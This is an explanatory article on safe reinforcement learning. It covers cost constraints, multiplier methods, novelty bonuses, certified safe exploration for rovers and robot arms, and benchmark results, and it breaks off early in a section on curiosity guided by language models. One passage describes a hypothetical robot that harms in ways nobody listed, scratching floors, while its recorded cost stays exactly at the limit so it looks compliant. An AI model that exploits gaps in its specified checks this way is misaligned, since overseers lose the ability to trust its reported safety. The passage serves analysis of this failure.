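A constrained decision process is a decision process with a second signal, the cost, which is positive when something harmful happens. The agent has to

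maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where both are totals over an episode, usually discounted, and d is a limit the designer chooses. The version that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use allows several costs with a separate limit for each, so a robot could have one limit for broken objects and another for wear on its joints.

Suppose the tidying robot can carry laundry to the basket by two routes. The safe route gives a reward of 0.6 per trip, and the robot breaks nothing. The risky route gives a reward of 1 but runs past a shelf of vases, and the robot breaks a vase on one trip in five, so the expected harm is 0.2 vases per trip. The designer limits expected harm to 0.05 vases per trip, or one vase in 20 trips.

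If the robot takes the risky route on a share p of its trips, its expected cost is 0.2p and its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.4p. The cost reaches the limit at p = 0.25. The best policy therefore takes the risky route a quarter of the time, at random, and earns 0.7 per trip.

### Putting a price on harm

The multiplier method turns the limit into a price, λ, that the agent pays for each unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

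1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm averages the cost of those episodes.
3. It changes the price to λ + α × (average cost − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size α is a small number.
4. It adjusts the policy to increase reward − λ × cost.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint. (Chen and colleagues used the same device to tune a novelty bonus.)

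In the example, the risky route is worth 1 − 0.2λ, which equals the safe route's 0.6 when λ = 2. The robot always takes the risky route when λ is below 2 and never takes it when λ is above 2. At exactly 2, it can mix the routes in the proportion that meets the limit. The multiplier also measures how much more reward the robot could earn under a looser limit. Raising d by 0.01 would let it take the risky route on another 5 per cent of trips and earn 0.02 more per trip, which is 2 for each unit added to d.

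A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but would have to guess how large to make it. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. The robot accumulated very high costs with a penalty of 1, while a penalty of 5 made it avoid the costs but never learn to earn any reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robot models that act on images and instructions, uses an adjustable multiplier because, with a fixed penalty, behaviour that earns a lot of reward can remain preferred even when its cost exceeds the limit.

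### How a novelty bonus upsets the price

Suppose the robot has settled at λ = 2 and the risky route then gains a novelty bonus of 0.3, perhaps because someone has put new objects on the shelf. The risky route is now worth 1.3 − 0.2λ, so λ has to rise to 3.5 before the robot will take the safe route at all. The best mix is still one risky trip in four, because the bonus raises the risky route's value without changing its expected harm.

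The robot takes the risky route every time until the penalty weight reaches 3.5. The route's expected harm is 0.2, four times the limit of 0.05. If α = 0.1, each update raises the weight by 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.015, so it takes 100 updates to rise from 2 to 3.5. If the bonus then disappears, the risky route is worth only 1 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.3, and the robot avoids it completely. Each update now lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it takes 300 updates to return to 2.

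| Phase | Multiplier | Updates | Risky trips | Expected cost per trip | Task reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 2 | – | 25% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Bonus of 0.3 | rises from 2 to 3.5 | 100 | 100% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Bonus gone | falls from 3.5 to 2 | 300 | 0% | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot is too reckless while the bonus lasts and too cautious afterwards. Fading the bonus slowly solves the excess caution. With a bonus of b, the right penalty for breaking a vase is 2 + 5b, and the multiplier can track this penalty as it falls if the bonus takes at least 300 updates to disappear. The recklessness is harder to fix because this method raises the penalty only while the robot is breaking more vases than the limit allows.

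Any newly learned behaviour can have this effect. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed near its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting with a multiplier of 1,000 in simpler tasks. This kept the agents within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward.

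Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trace the delay to the update rule. The multiplier equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations, so it responds to accumulated violations and not to the current one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, had seen costs and multipliers oscillate throughout training for this reason. They added two terms, one based on the size of the current violation and the other on how fast the cost is changing. In the example, a term equal to ten times the current violation would add 1.5 to the multiplier as soon as the robot switched to the risky route, instead of after 100 updates.

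These terms reduced the swings, but Zhang and colleagues report that the settings are hard to choose and rarely carry over from one task to another. Their own method estimates what is pushing the cost up or down and corrects for it. It cut the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent and their size by up to 89 per cent. It also starts with a looser limit, to leave room for early exploration, and tightens it smoothly. The looser limit is harmless in a simulator, but in a real flat the designer would be accepting extra breakages at the start.

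### Checking the cost before each update

Constrained policy optimisation, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to prevent violations instead of reacting to them. Before each update, it uses data from the current policy to predict how much reward and harm slightly different policies would produce. Among the policies that keep predicted harm within the limit and differ from the current policy by no more than a set amount, δ, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It calculates a new multiplier for each update, so it never relies on an outdated one. If the robot already had an accurate estimate of how often it broke vases on the risky route, a new bonus would not lead this method to choose more risky trips than the limit allows.

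The predictions can be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the result:

cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change, across all states, in expected future cost when the new policy rather than the old one chooses the next action. With δ = 0.01 and a discount rate γ of 0.99, the bound allows an excess of 1,400 × ε. If the cost is never more than 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07.

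The method did much better in practice than this bound guarantees. In five simulated tasks it kept costs close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. When an approximation error pushed a policy over the limit and no small change could bring it back within the limit, the method used the next update only to reduce the cost. However, Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods did as well or better in a later comparison on the Safety Gym benchmark.

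### Safe at the end or safe throughout

Over the 400 updates in the two-route example, the robot's average cost was exactly 0.05, which was its limit. The average always equals the limit when the multiplier returns to an earlier value without having touched zero, because the multiplier is a running sum of violations. A designer who checked only the average would conclude that the robot had kept to its limit, although it broke vases at four times the permitted rate for 100 updates.

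*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "error cancellations" and distinguishes two ways of adding up violations:

- The weaker measure sums cost − d over all rounds, so caution in one round makes up for harm in another.
- The stronger measure sums only the amounts by which the cost exceeded d.

In the example, the weaker total is 0 and the stronger total is 100 × 0.15 = 15. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the existing guarantees for multiplier methods used the weaker measure, which lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. A car that crashes into a wall cannot make up for it by driving too carefully in the next episode. Those guarantees also applied to a policy drawn at random from all the policies tried during training, not to the last one. Stooke and colleagues note that the usual convergence proofs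 assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

Müller and colleagues proved the first guarantee of the stronger kind for an efficient method that updates the policy and multiplier together. Their algorithm adds a small entropy bonus and pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at each update, so that the policy settles instead of oscillating. The average violation per episode then tends to zero, although early violations still happen. The proof covers finite numbers of states and actions and assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

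### An average or every episode

Even a policy that meets its limit throughout training may do serious harm in some episodes. A limit of 25 on expected cost allows a cost of 25 in every episode, but it also allows a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the others. In the two-route example, the robot exceeds 0.05 on any trip in which it breaks a vase, because each broken vase has a cost of 1.

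If the designer instead required an expected cost of at most 0.05 on every trip, given the route chosen, the robot could never take the risky route. It would earn 0.6 instead of 0.7, a seventh less, and would stop learning about the shelf.

One way to enforce a limit in each episode is to include the remaining budget in the agent's observations, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compare their own method with two that do this, Sauté and Simmer. Another way is to have a neural network set a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the swings in training worse, and that the network can penalize the agent too heavily for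 being in safe places near hazards. The paper proposes a more stable way to train the network.

### Why unfamiliar danger looks cheap

All these methods depend on the agent's estimates of future cost. Gao and colleagues compared such estimates with true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for constrained policy optimisation and for the improved multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training. This happens because an agent over its cost limit looks for actions with low estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low by chance.

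The agent's estimates of harm are noisiest where it has the least data. Suppose the robot can pass the shelf on the left or the right, and each way breaks a vase one time in five. If it tries each way once, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them looks completely safe. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.04, although the true rate is 0.2. After 100 tries of each, it averages about 0.18. A count-based bonus is largest after the fewest tries, so it draws the agent most strongly to the places where its estimates of harm are least reliable.

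Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

extra cost = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ) over the 10 most similar remembered states),

with ξ = 0.001. If all ten are identical to the current state, the extra cost is 3.16 before rescaling. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. This works like a count-based bonus in reverse, because repeated visits to danger make similar states more expensive. The algorithm adjusts the weight on the extra cost by comparing its estimates with observed costs, and the weight shrinks to zero over training so that it does not distort the final estimates.

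Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each method six times for 10 million steps. Four were navigation tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark. In the other four, simulated robots ran under a speed limit. In the running tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training, matching Sauté and Simmer on safety and earning more reward. In the navigation tasks, it reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the other methods, or more.

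A further test suggests that general caution did not cause the improvement. When the researchers replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agent earned less reward, and it broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3.

The memory contains only dangers the agent has already met, so it gives little protection against a new kind of danger. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing records in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe experience is too expensive. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for agents that learn from recorded data, raises the estimated harm of unfamiliar actions as well as known unsafe ones. This works directly against a novelty bonus. To permit a first visit with any assurance of safety, the agent needs a model that can predict danger in places it has not visited.

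### What the benchmarks show

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods with an ordinary agent that ignored costs. The comparison used eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and limited the average cost per episode to 25. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and each result combines ten runs. The table shows how often each method's final policy met the limit, and in how many of the 24 task versions it earned the most reward while staying within the limit.

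| Method | Met the limit | Best safe result |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12% | 2 |
| Cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| Multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| Multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' extra terms | 79% | 1 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 |
| Penalty that grows after violations (P3O) | 71% | 8 |
| Limited policy changes (FOCOPS) | 83% | 6 |
| Alternating between reward and cost (CRPO) | 58% | 3 |

The plain multiplier was the safest but often earned little reward. The growing penalty had the best result most often, but in a comparison of four methods on the easiest level, it violated the limit most during training on nearly every task. When a simulated humanoid had to run under a speed limit, this method's average excess during training was larger than the whole budget, although its final policy was safe. Stooke and colleagues' extra terms look worse than the plain multiplier in the table, but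 they led to fewer violations during training wherever either method had any. A designer who trains in a simulator may reasonably choose by the final policy, but one who trains a robot in the real world cannot ignore violations during training.

On two tasks at the easiest level, every method in that comparison noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. In the hardest version of a task where a two-legged robot walks between hazards, agents that trained under the limit from the start became so cautious that they left much of their budget unused. Agents that first trained without a limit made better use of it. But on a task with a robot arm, training first without a limit left most methods above the limit at the end.

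These experiments provide little evidence about robots that learn from cameras, because on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a limit. None of the experiments used a novelty bonus, so they do not measure how much a bonus adds to the violations.

### Ranking urgent needs above curiosity

A designer can also keep novelty and the agent's other needs separate, and rank them. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, tested this on an agent with an energy supply, physical health and curiosity. The method, C-MORE, estimates a long-run value for each need and picks the action that maximises

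−exp(−(energy − 5)) − exp(−(health − 5)) − exp(−curiosity).

The 5s give energy and health priority. When energy and curiosity are both 2, a small gain in energy counts about 148 times as much as an equal gain in curiosity. If energy rises to 7 while curiosity stays at 2, equal small gains in each count the same. The curiosity term can never rise above zero, so no amount of novelty can make up for a serious lack of energy, whereas enough novelty could in an ordinary sum of rewards.

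The agents moved around two grids with charging points, hazards and richer resources further away. Every move used energy. Al-Husaini and Rolf ran each agent ten times for 100,000 steps and measured how often its running total for each need was clearly negative.

| Grid and need | Rewards added together | Ranked needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small grid, health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
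| Large grid, energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large grid, health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

The ranked agent found the distant resources faster and more consistently than the other agent in the small grid, and about as well in the large one. However, the curiosity reward could approach 7.85 per step before weighting, while a move used only 0.1 units of energy. A smaller weight on curiosity might have closed much of the gap between the agents, though the designer would have had to find that weight. Al-Husaini and Rolf also tried only a few priority settings, and unlike a constraint, ranking the needs does not set a fixed limit on harm.

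### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that a cost covers only the harms that someone thought to specify. In one CRAX task, the agent pushes a block to a goal. The agent incurs a cost if it enters a hazard zone, but pushing the block through one incurs no cost. If the zone represented a flower bed, the agent could crush the flowers with the block and still have a perfect safety record.

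Novelty bonuses make such omissions more serious. Suppose the laundry robot discovers a third route, which earns the same 0.6 as the safe one but scratches the floor. The designer never listed scratches, so the recorded cost is zero. Without a bonus, the robot has no reason to prefer this route to the safe one. If both the third route and the route past the vases carry a bonus of 0.3, the best policy for the training reward takes the vase route on a quarter of trips and scratches the floor on all the others. The recorded cost is exactly 0.05, so the robot appears to the designer to be keeping to its limit.

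Defenders of constraints reply that listing harms is still easier than writing a complete objective. Achiam and colleagues argue that specifying a reward and some constraints is often more convenient than designing all of an agent's behaviour through the reward. Tomilin and colleagues add that a penalty inside the reward leaves the designer to balance safety against performance. An owner can set and check a limit of one broken vase in 20 trips, but few people could say how many socks a vase is worth. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines robot tasks entirely by constraints, so that the algorithm sets the weights between objectives.

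This reply is convincing about the weights, because a designer who leaves the vases out of a single reward function has the same problem and must also guess the right penalty for everything else. But the reply does not answer the objection about missing harms. The designer can add scratches to the list after seeing them on the floor, which is enough when somebody notices the damage and it is cheap to repair. Permanent or hard-to-see harms have to be on the list before the agent starts to explore.

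## Exploring only where safety can be shown

A limit on expected harm lets an agent learn what is dangerous by doing some damage. When even one accident is unacceptable, the agent must judge a place safe before going there for the first time. Several methods do this in the same way. The agent starts in a region, or with a policy, that the designer already knows is safe. It models everything else and estimates how wrong the model could be. It assumes the worst case when checking safety, uses a more optimistic estimate when planning for reward, and gathers information only where the safety check allows. Such an agent may never find the best policy, so the theorem that an agent guaranteed to find it must try everything does not apply.

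### A rover that certifies the ground ahead

Suppose a planetary rover can measure a safety margin for the ground beneath it. The rover is safe where the margin is 0 or more and may tip over where it is negative. The designer knows that the margin changes by at most 1 between neighboring cells on the map. If the rover measures a margin of 3 where it stands, the next three cells in any direction must have margins of at least 2, 1 and 0. All three can therefore join the safe set, which contains the states already shown, with high probability, to respect the safety limit. The fourth cell could have a margin of −1, so it stays out.

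The rover drives to the third cell and measures again. If the margin there is 2, two more cells join the safe set. If it is 0, none do, and the rover has to try another direction. In general, a new cell joins if some cell already in the set satisfies

lowest plausible margin there − L × distance to the new cell ≥ 0,

where L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance.

Real sensors are noisy, so the rover has a range of plausible margins for each cell. Suppose the range is 1 to 3. The pessimistic end certifies one cell ahead as safe, while the optimistic end would certify three. Further measurements from the same spot could settle whether the second and third cells are safe. Cells like the one the rover is standing on are called expanders, because measuring them might enlarge the safe set. An unfamiliar cell is not an expander if measuring it could not enlarge the safe set,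 however uncertain its margin.

The rule also keeps the rover out of some safe places. Suppose it comes to a narrow pass where the true margin is 0.5 in every cell. The rover could drive through without harm, but a margin of 0.5 in one cell doesn't rule out −0.5 in the next. More measurements don't help, because 0.5 is the correct value. If the pass is the only way into a valley, the rover will never see the valley, whatever is there.

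### Getting there and back

The rule came from methods for tuning machines, where an engineer can try any safe setting at any time. Because a rover has to travel between locations, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) added two conditions. The rover must be able to reach a new cell through safe cells, and it must be able to get back. The second condition matters in places like a crater, where the floor may be level but the rover may be unable to climb out.

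Their algorithm, SafeMDP, estimates the margins with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each place an estimate and a standard deviation based on measurements nearby. It repeats four steps:

1. Add the cells that pass the safety rule and allow a safe journey in both directions.
2. Find the expanders in the enlarged set.
3. Drive to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path.
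4. Measure, and update the model.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state. They also proved that after a finite number of measurements it has certified everything that any method could certify from the same start to the same accuracy. The rover therefore misses the valley because of limits on the information available to it, and a better algorithm working from the same assumptions would miss it too.

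They tested SafeMDP on height data from Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements. A version that ignored the return journey soon got stuck. A version without a safety limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. Another version stayed within the safe set but always measured the most uncertain place instead of the most uncertain expander, and it covered only a small part of the area. This version is the closest to a novelty bonus restricted to safe places, and its result suggests that seeking novelty is a poor way to explore even when it is safe.

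Caution can also increase how much an agent explores. In an earlier test on Martian terrain, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* compared two rovers that both received an exploration bonus. One had to keep a 98 per cent chance of being able to return, and it covered more ground than the unrestricted rover, which soon got stuck in a crater.

The 2016 test used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires. For a 5 per cent chance of any failure over 525 measurements, the theorem's formula gives ranges hundreds of times wider. Turchetta and colleagues chose the narrower ranges because the theoretical ones lead to very conservative behaviour, and they also tuned the model to the terrain. The test is evidence that the algorithm can work well in practice, but the theorem does not cover the rover as tested.

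SafeMDP only maps safe ground. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Wachi and Sui tested it on a simulated Mars rover that also had rewards to collect. SafeMDP collected 34 per cent of the reward that a rover with full knowledge of the terrain and rewards would have collected. Wachi and Sui's own method, which stops expanding the safe set when more safe ground would no longer matter for reward, collected more.

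### When the rover slips

Both methods assume that the rover always ends up where it was sent. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, because wheels skid on sand and pushed objects move unpredictably. Its method takes a destination from another exploration algorithm, which may ignore safety, and looks for a safe way to get there.

The method first certifies cells from measurements, as before. It then keeps only the cells from which the rover is certain to get back, however it slips on the way. Finally, it removes any cell for which every attempt to reach it could land the rover outside the remaining set. A rover that moves exactly can travel along a strip of safe ground one cell wide, but a rover that can slide sideways also needs safe cells on both sides of its path.

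For a map divided into cells, these rules keep the rover safe and able to return if the uncertainty ranges are right and the designer has listed every way the rover can slip. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues dropped the guarantee of return to make the calculation practical. The rover still checks where it might land before each move, but it can get stuck.

They compared the method with an earlier one that assumes exact movement, which they modified to check its next step and replan. In the cell-based test, a move went as intended only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any too far. The "relaxed" versions narrow their uncertainty ranges by 1 per cent whenever they run out of places to measure, down to 1.45 standard deviations. The table gives rounded percentages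 of runs.

| Test | Method | Reached goal safely | Broke the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, 80 runs | Exact movement assumed | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Cells, 80 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | Exact movement assumed | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | Exact movement assumed, relaxed | 48% | 51% | under 1% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% | 23% |
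| Continuous, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Bottles, 55 runs | Exact movement assumed, relaxed | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Bottles, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed, less assumed noise | 82% | 4% | 15% |
| Bottles, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed, more assumed noise | 76% | 0% | 24% |

Allowing for slips made a far larger difference than any other choice. The last column shows the drawback of caution. In 23 per cent of runs in the continuous test, the stricter version stayed within the limit but failed to reach the goal. Relaxing it eliminated nearly all of these failures, and the share of runs that broke the limit rose by only three percentage points. That is a good trade if the limit protects a bottle of water, but a designer protecting a person would probably prefer the stricter version.

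Shinde and colleagues also ran their method on a real robot arm, which had to cross a table by pushing between crisp cans weighted with rocks and foam. The arm reached the goal in both of the layouts they show and kept every can within the tipping limit. The baseline moved straight towards the goal without accounting for safety and knocked cans over, so the test shows that their method works on a real arm, but not how it compares with other methods that account for safety.

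### A safe policy to fall back on

Maps of certified cells become impractical when a state has dozens of dimensions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a safe place. Its agent, SOOPER, has a cautious fallback policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The fallback does the task badly but keeps expected cost within its limit.

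Before each action, SOOPER adds up

cost so far + estimated cost of this action followed by the fallback policy + a penalty for uncertainty.

If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 5, the tidying robot has already incurred a cost of 2, and a shortcut through the study should add 1. If the model is vague about the study, the penalty might be 3. The sum is then 6, and the fallback drives the robot round by the corridor. Once the robot has seen more of the study, the penalty may fall to 1.5, which brings the sum down to 4.5 and allows the same shortcut. (The real calculation also discounts future costs.)

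The agent plans by practising inside its learned model, where it can crash without doing damage. A practice run ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can earn more reward that way. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending practice runs at this point, the agent kept incurring high safety costs and failed to reach the best safe performance.

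During practice, the agent also receives a novelty bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. The same uncertainty therefore both increases the reward for unfamiliar actions and adds a penalty that can rule them out. The bonus encourages exploration, which reveals better ways to do the task and shrinks the penalties that keep the agent from using them.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during training keeps expected cost within the limit. They also bounded the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy. If the amount left to learn grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode tends to zero. Earlier methods of this kind often explored first and did the task later, so their guarantees covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance before it. The proofs assume smooth dynamics, bell-shaped random disturbances,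 a model whose uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics, and a fallback that is safe under every model the designer initially considers plausible.

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback under slightly wrong physics and then let each method learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit on the same task. The other methods included an ordinary multiplier method and SAILR, an earlier method that also hands control to a safe policy. The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its fallback policy and stayed within the cost limit.

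A fallback policy can help an agent learn as well as prevent accidents. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal that a simulated robot had to find. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned the new task, while agents that started from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes. A fallback that only braked was as safe, but the agent using it learned more slowly.

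They also varied the size of the novelty bonus on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. With too small a bonus, the agent failed to expand the range of things it could safely do. With too large a bonus, it spent its early episodes on exploration that earned little reward. An intermediate bonus worked best, though the size mattered less as training went on. Too little curiosity therefore hindered the designer's goal even in a system built around caution.

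### Requiring information instead of rewarding it

The difficulty of choosing the size of the bonus led several of the same researchers to a method without one. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make exploration a minimum requirement. Before each episode, the agent looks for the policy that

maximises expected reward, subject to a safe expected cost and at least a set amount of uncertainty along the way.

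Suppose that the agent has three safe policies to choose from:

| Policy | Expected reward | Uncertainty along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 10 | 1 |
| Partly new route | 9 | 3 |
| Wholly new route | 4 | 8 |

If the designer requires an uncertainty of at least 2, the agent takes the partly new route and gives up one point of reward to learn something. If the designer instead uses a bonus, the agent takes that route only if each unit of uncertainty is worth between 0.5 and 1 points. With a smaller bonus it stays on the familiar route, and with a larger one it takes the wholly new route. If the familiar route already had an uncertainty of 2, the requirement would change nothing, but a large bonus would still make the agent leave that route. Once no safe policy meets the requirement, the agent stops exploring and only maximises reward.

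To keep the agent safe, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty, whereas this method draws a set of complete models of how the world might work and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit in every one. For example, a robot car with five such models rejects a plan if even one model predicts that the car would hit a tyre too hard. After each episode, the agent corrects the models wherever the new data rule out their predictions.

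Vignola and colleagues proved that this keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit, with high probability, if at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth and the agent leaves a small gap below the limit. The number of models needed can be very large. If a sampled model had a 1 in 10 chance of being close in each dimension of the state, its chance of being close in all seven dimensions of a car's state would be 1 in 10 million, and the agent would need about 30 million models to be 95 per cent sure of having a good one. The experiments used 30 models in small simulations and 5 on a real car. Vignola and colleagues say that the theorems do not cover the neural-network version used on the car.

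They also proved that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy close to the best reachable one. A policy is reachable if a continuous series of small changes leads to it from the starting policy, and every policy along the way is safe by a set margin. As with the rover's narrow pass, a safe option can be out of reach. A car may be safe if it passes well to the left or well to the right of an obstacle, but not if it aims anywhere in between. If it starts with a policy that goes left, the guarantee does not cover policies that go right, even if the right-hand side is much faster.

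In two simulated swing-up tasks, the method came close to the best possible reward without exceeding the limit. A version that checked safety only against the average model exceeded the limit in both. On one of the tasks, the method also learned faster than another method that spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. In five larger simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, it stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER.

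The real car first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving, and then drove 75 episodes in each of three training runs. It improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit on the energy lost in collisions, which was set to allow light contact with the tyres. The version that relied on an average lost more energy in collisions.

With this method, the designer still has to choose how much uncertainty to require. If the requirement is too high, no safe policy can meet it and exploration ends almost immediately, but if it is too low, the agent learns slowly. In theory, a poor choice affects only how well the agent does the task, because the safety check is separate.

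### How much data safety costs

An agent that may only take actions certified as safe collects less informative data, so it should need more data to learn. How much more depends mostly on the safe policy it starts with. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) analyses an agent that mixes an exploring policy with a safe baseline so that the cost limits hold in every episode.

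Suppose the baseline's expected cost is 0.1 below the limit, and the exploring policy might exceed the limit by 0.3. If the agent explores in a randomly chosen share p of episodes, the limit holds as long as 0.3p ≤ 0.1(1 − p), so p can be at most 0.25. Each exploring episode therefore needs three baseline episodes to offset it. If the baseline is only 0.01 below the limit, each exploring episode needs thirty. The paper bounds the total number of baseline episodes, and therefore the reward the agent can lose in this phase. If training lasts much longer than the phase, this loss is small relative to the total reward.

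*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with costs that the agent doesn't know in advance. The agent runs only its safe policy until it has estimated the costs well enough, and then explores with policies that are all safe. Here too, the agent learns little about the task at first. The most optimistic result is the one stated in the title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022). In reward-free learning, the agent explores first and receives its task afterwards.

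Without a known safe policy, the designer has to accept some harm. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows it. Its agent may exceed the limit while exploring. The aim is for the total excess to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, where steps below the limit don't offset steps above it.

The guarantees look more expensive when the agent must certify a map cell by cell. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, proved that their rover finishes exploring within

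longest safe trip × number of cells × measurements needed per cell

steps. On their grid of 20 by 20 cells, the longest trip across open ground is 38 steps. With their settings, it takes up to 97 measurements to pin down a cell's margin to within 0.1. The bound is then about 1.5 million steps for 400 cells. The rover should need far fewer in practice, because each measurement also tells it something about neighbouring cells.

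Murali and colleagues' method deliberately uses more data to reduce computation. With a Gaussian process, doubling the number of measurements makes an update about eight times slower, whereas their simpler estimator takes the same time for every measurement. On Martian terrain, their method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while Wachi and Sui's took 10.73 seconds and had one. They also report that it certified nearly three times as many safe cells, but that comparison is doubtful because their figure of 1,979 is larger than the 1,600 cells in the map they describe.

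### When the model or the starting point is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the designer's assumptions are correct. Suppose the designer assumes that the rover's margin changes by at most 1 per cell, but it can change by 2. After measuring 3, the rover certifies three cells, but the second could have a margin of −1 and the third −3, so driving there could cause an accident. If the designer instead assumes 2 when the truth is 1, the rover certifies only one cell from the same measurement. It also can no longer cross ground where the margin is below 2, so it leaves safe ground unexplored.

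Shinde and colleagues attribute most of their method's violations and failures in the continuous test to poorly chosen settings in the model of danger. Their limits on slipping have the same weakness, since the designer must specify in advance how far the rover might slide. Wendl and colleagues' method tolerated more error in one respect. Its fallback policy was cautious enough to keep the agent within its limits despite random disturbances to the agent's actions that were absent from the policy's training.

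No setting of L works if danger begins abruptly. The floor at the top of a staircase is level up to the first step, so a household robot that measures only slope would certify the space beyond the edge as safe. The designer would have to give the robot a measurement that changes gradually as it approaches the stairs, such as the distance to the edge. Even then, the certificate covers only what the robot measures, and a rover that checks for steep slopes can still sink into soft sand.

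## Curiosity guided by human interests, and curiosity as a goal

A safe set limits where an agent may explore, but within those limits the agent can still spend its time on things nobody cares about. The tidying robot might arrange the same twelve forks in every possible order, since each arrangement is harmless and new. Researchers have therefore tried using language models trained on human writing to change what counts as interesting. Elon Musk has gone further and proposed making curiosity the guiding goal of a very powerful AI, arguing that such an AI would want humanity to continue.

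### Asking a language model what is worth learning

A bonus for learning progress keeps an agent from watching static forever, but not from endlessly rearranging forks, because the agent does get better at each new arrangement. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a second test that uses a language model to predict what people would find interesting.

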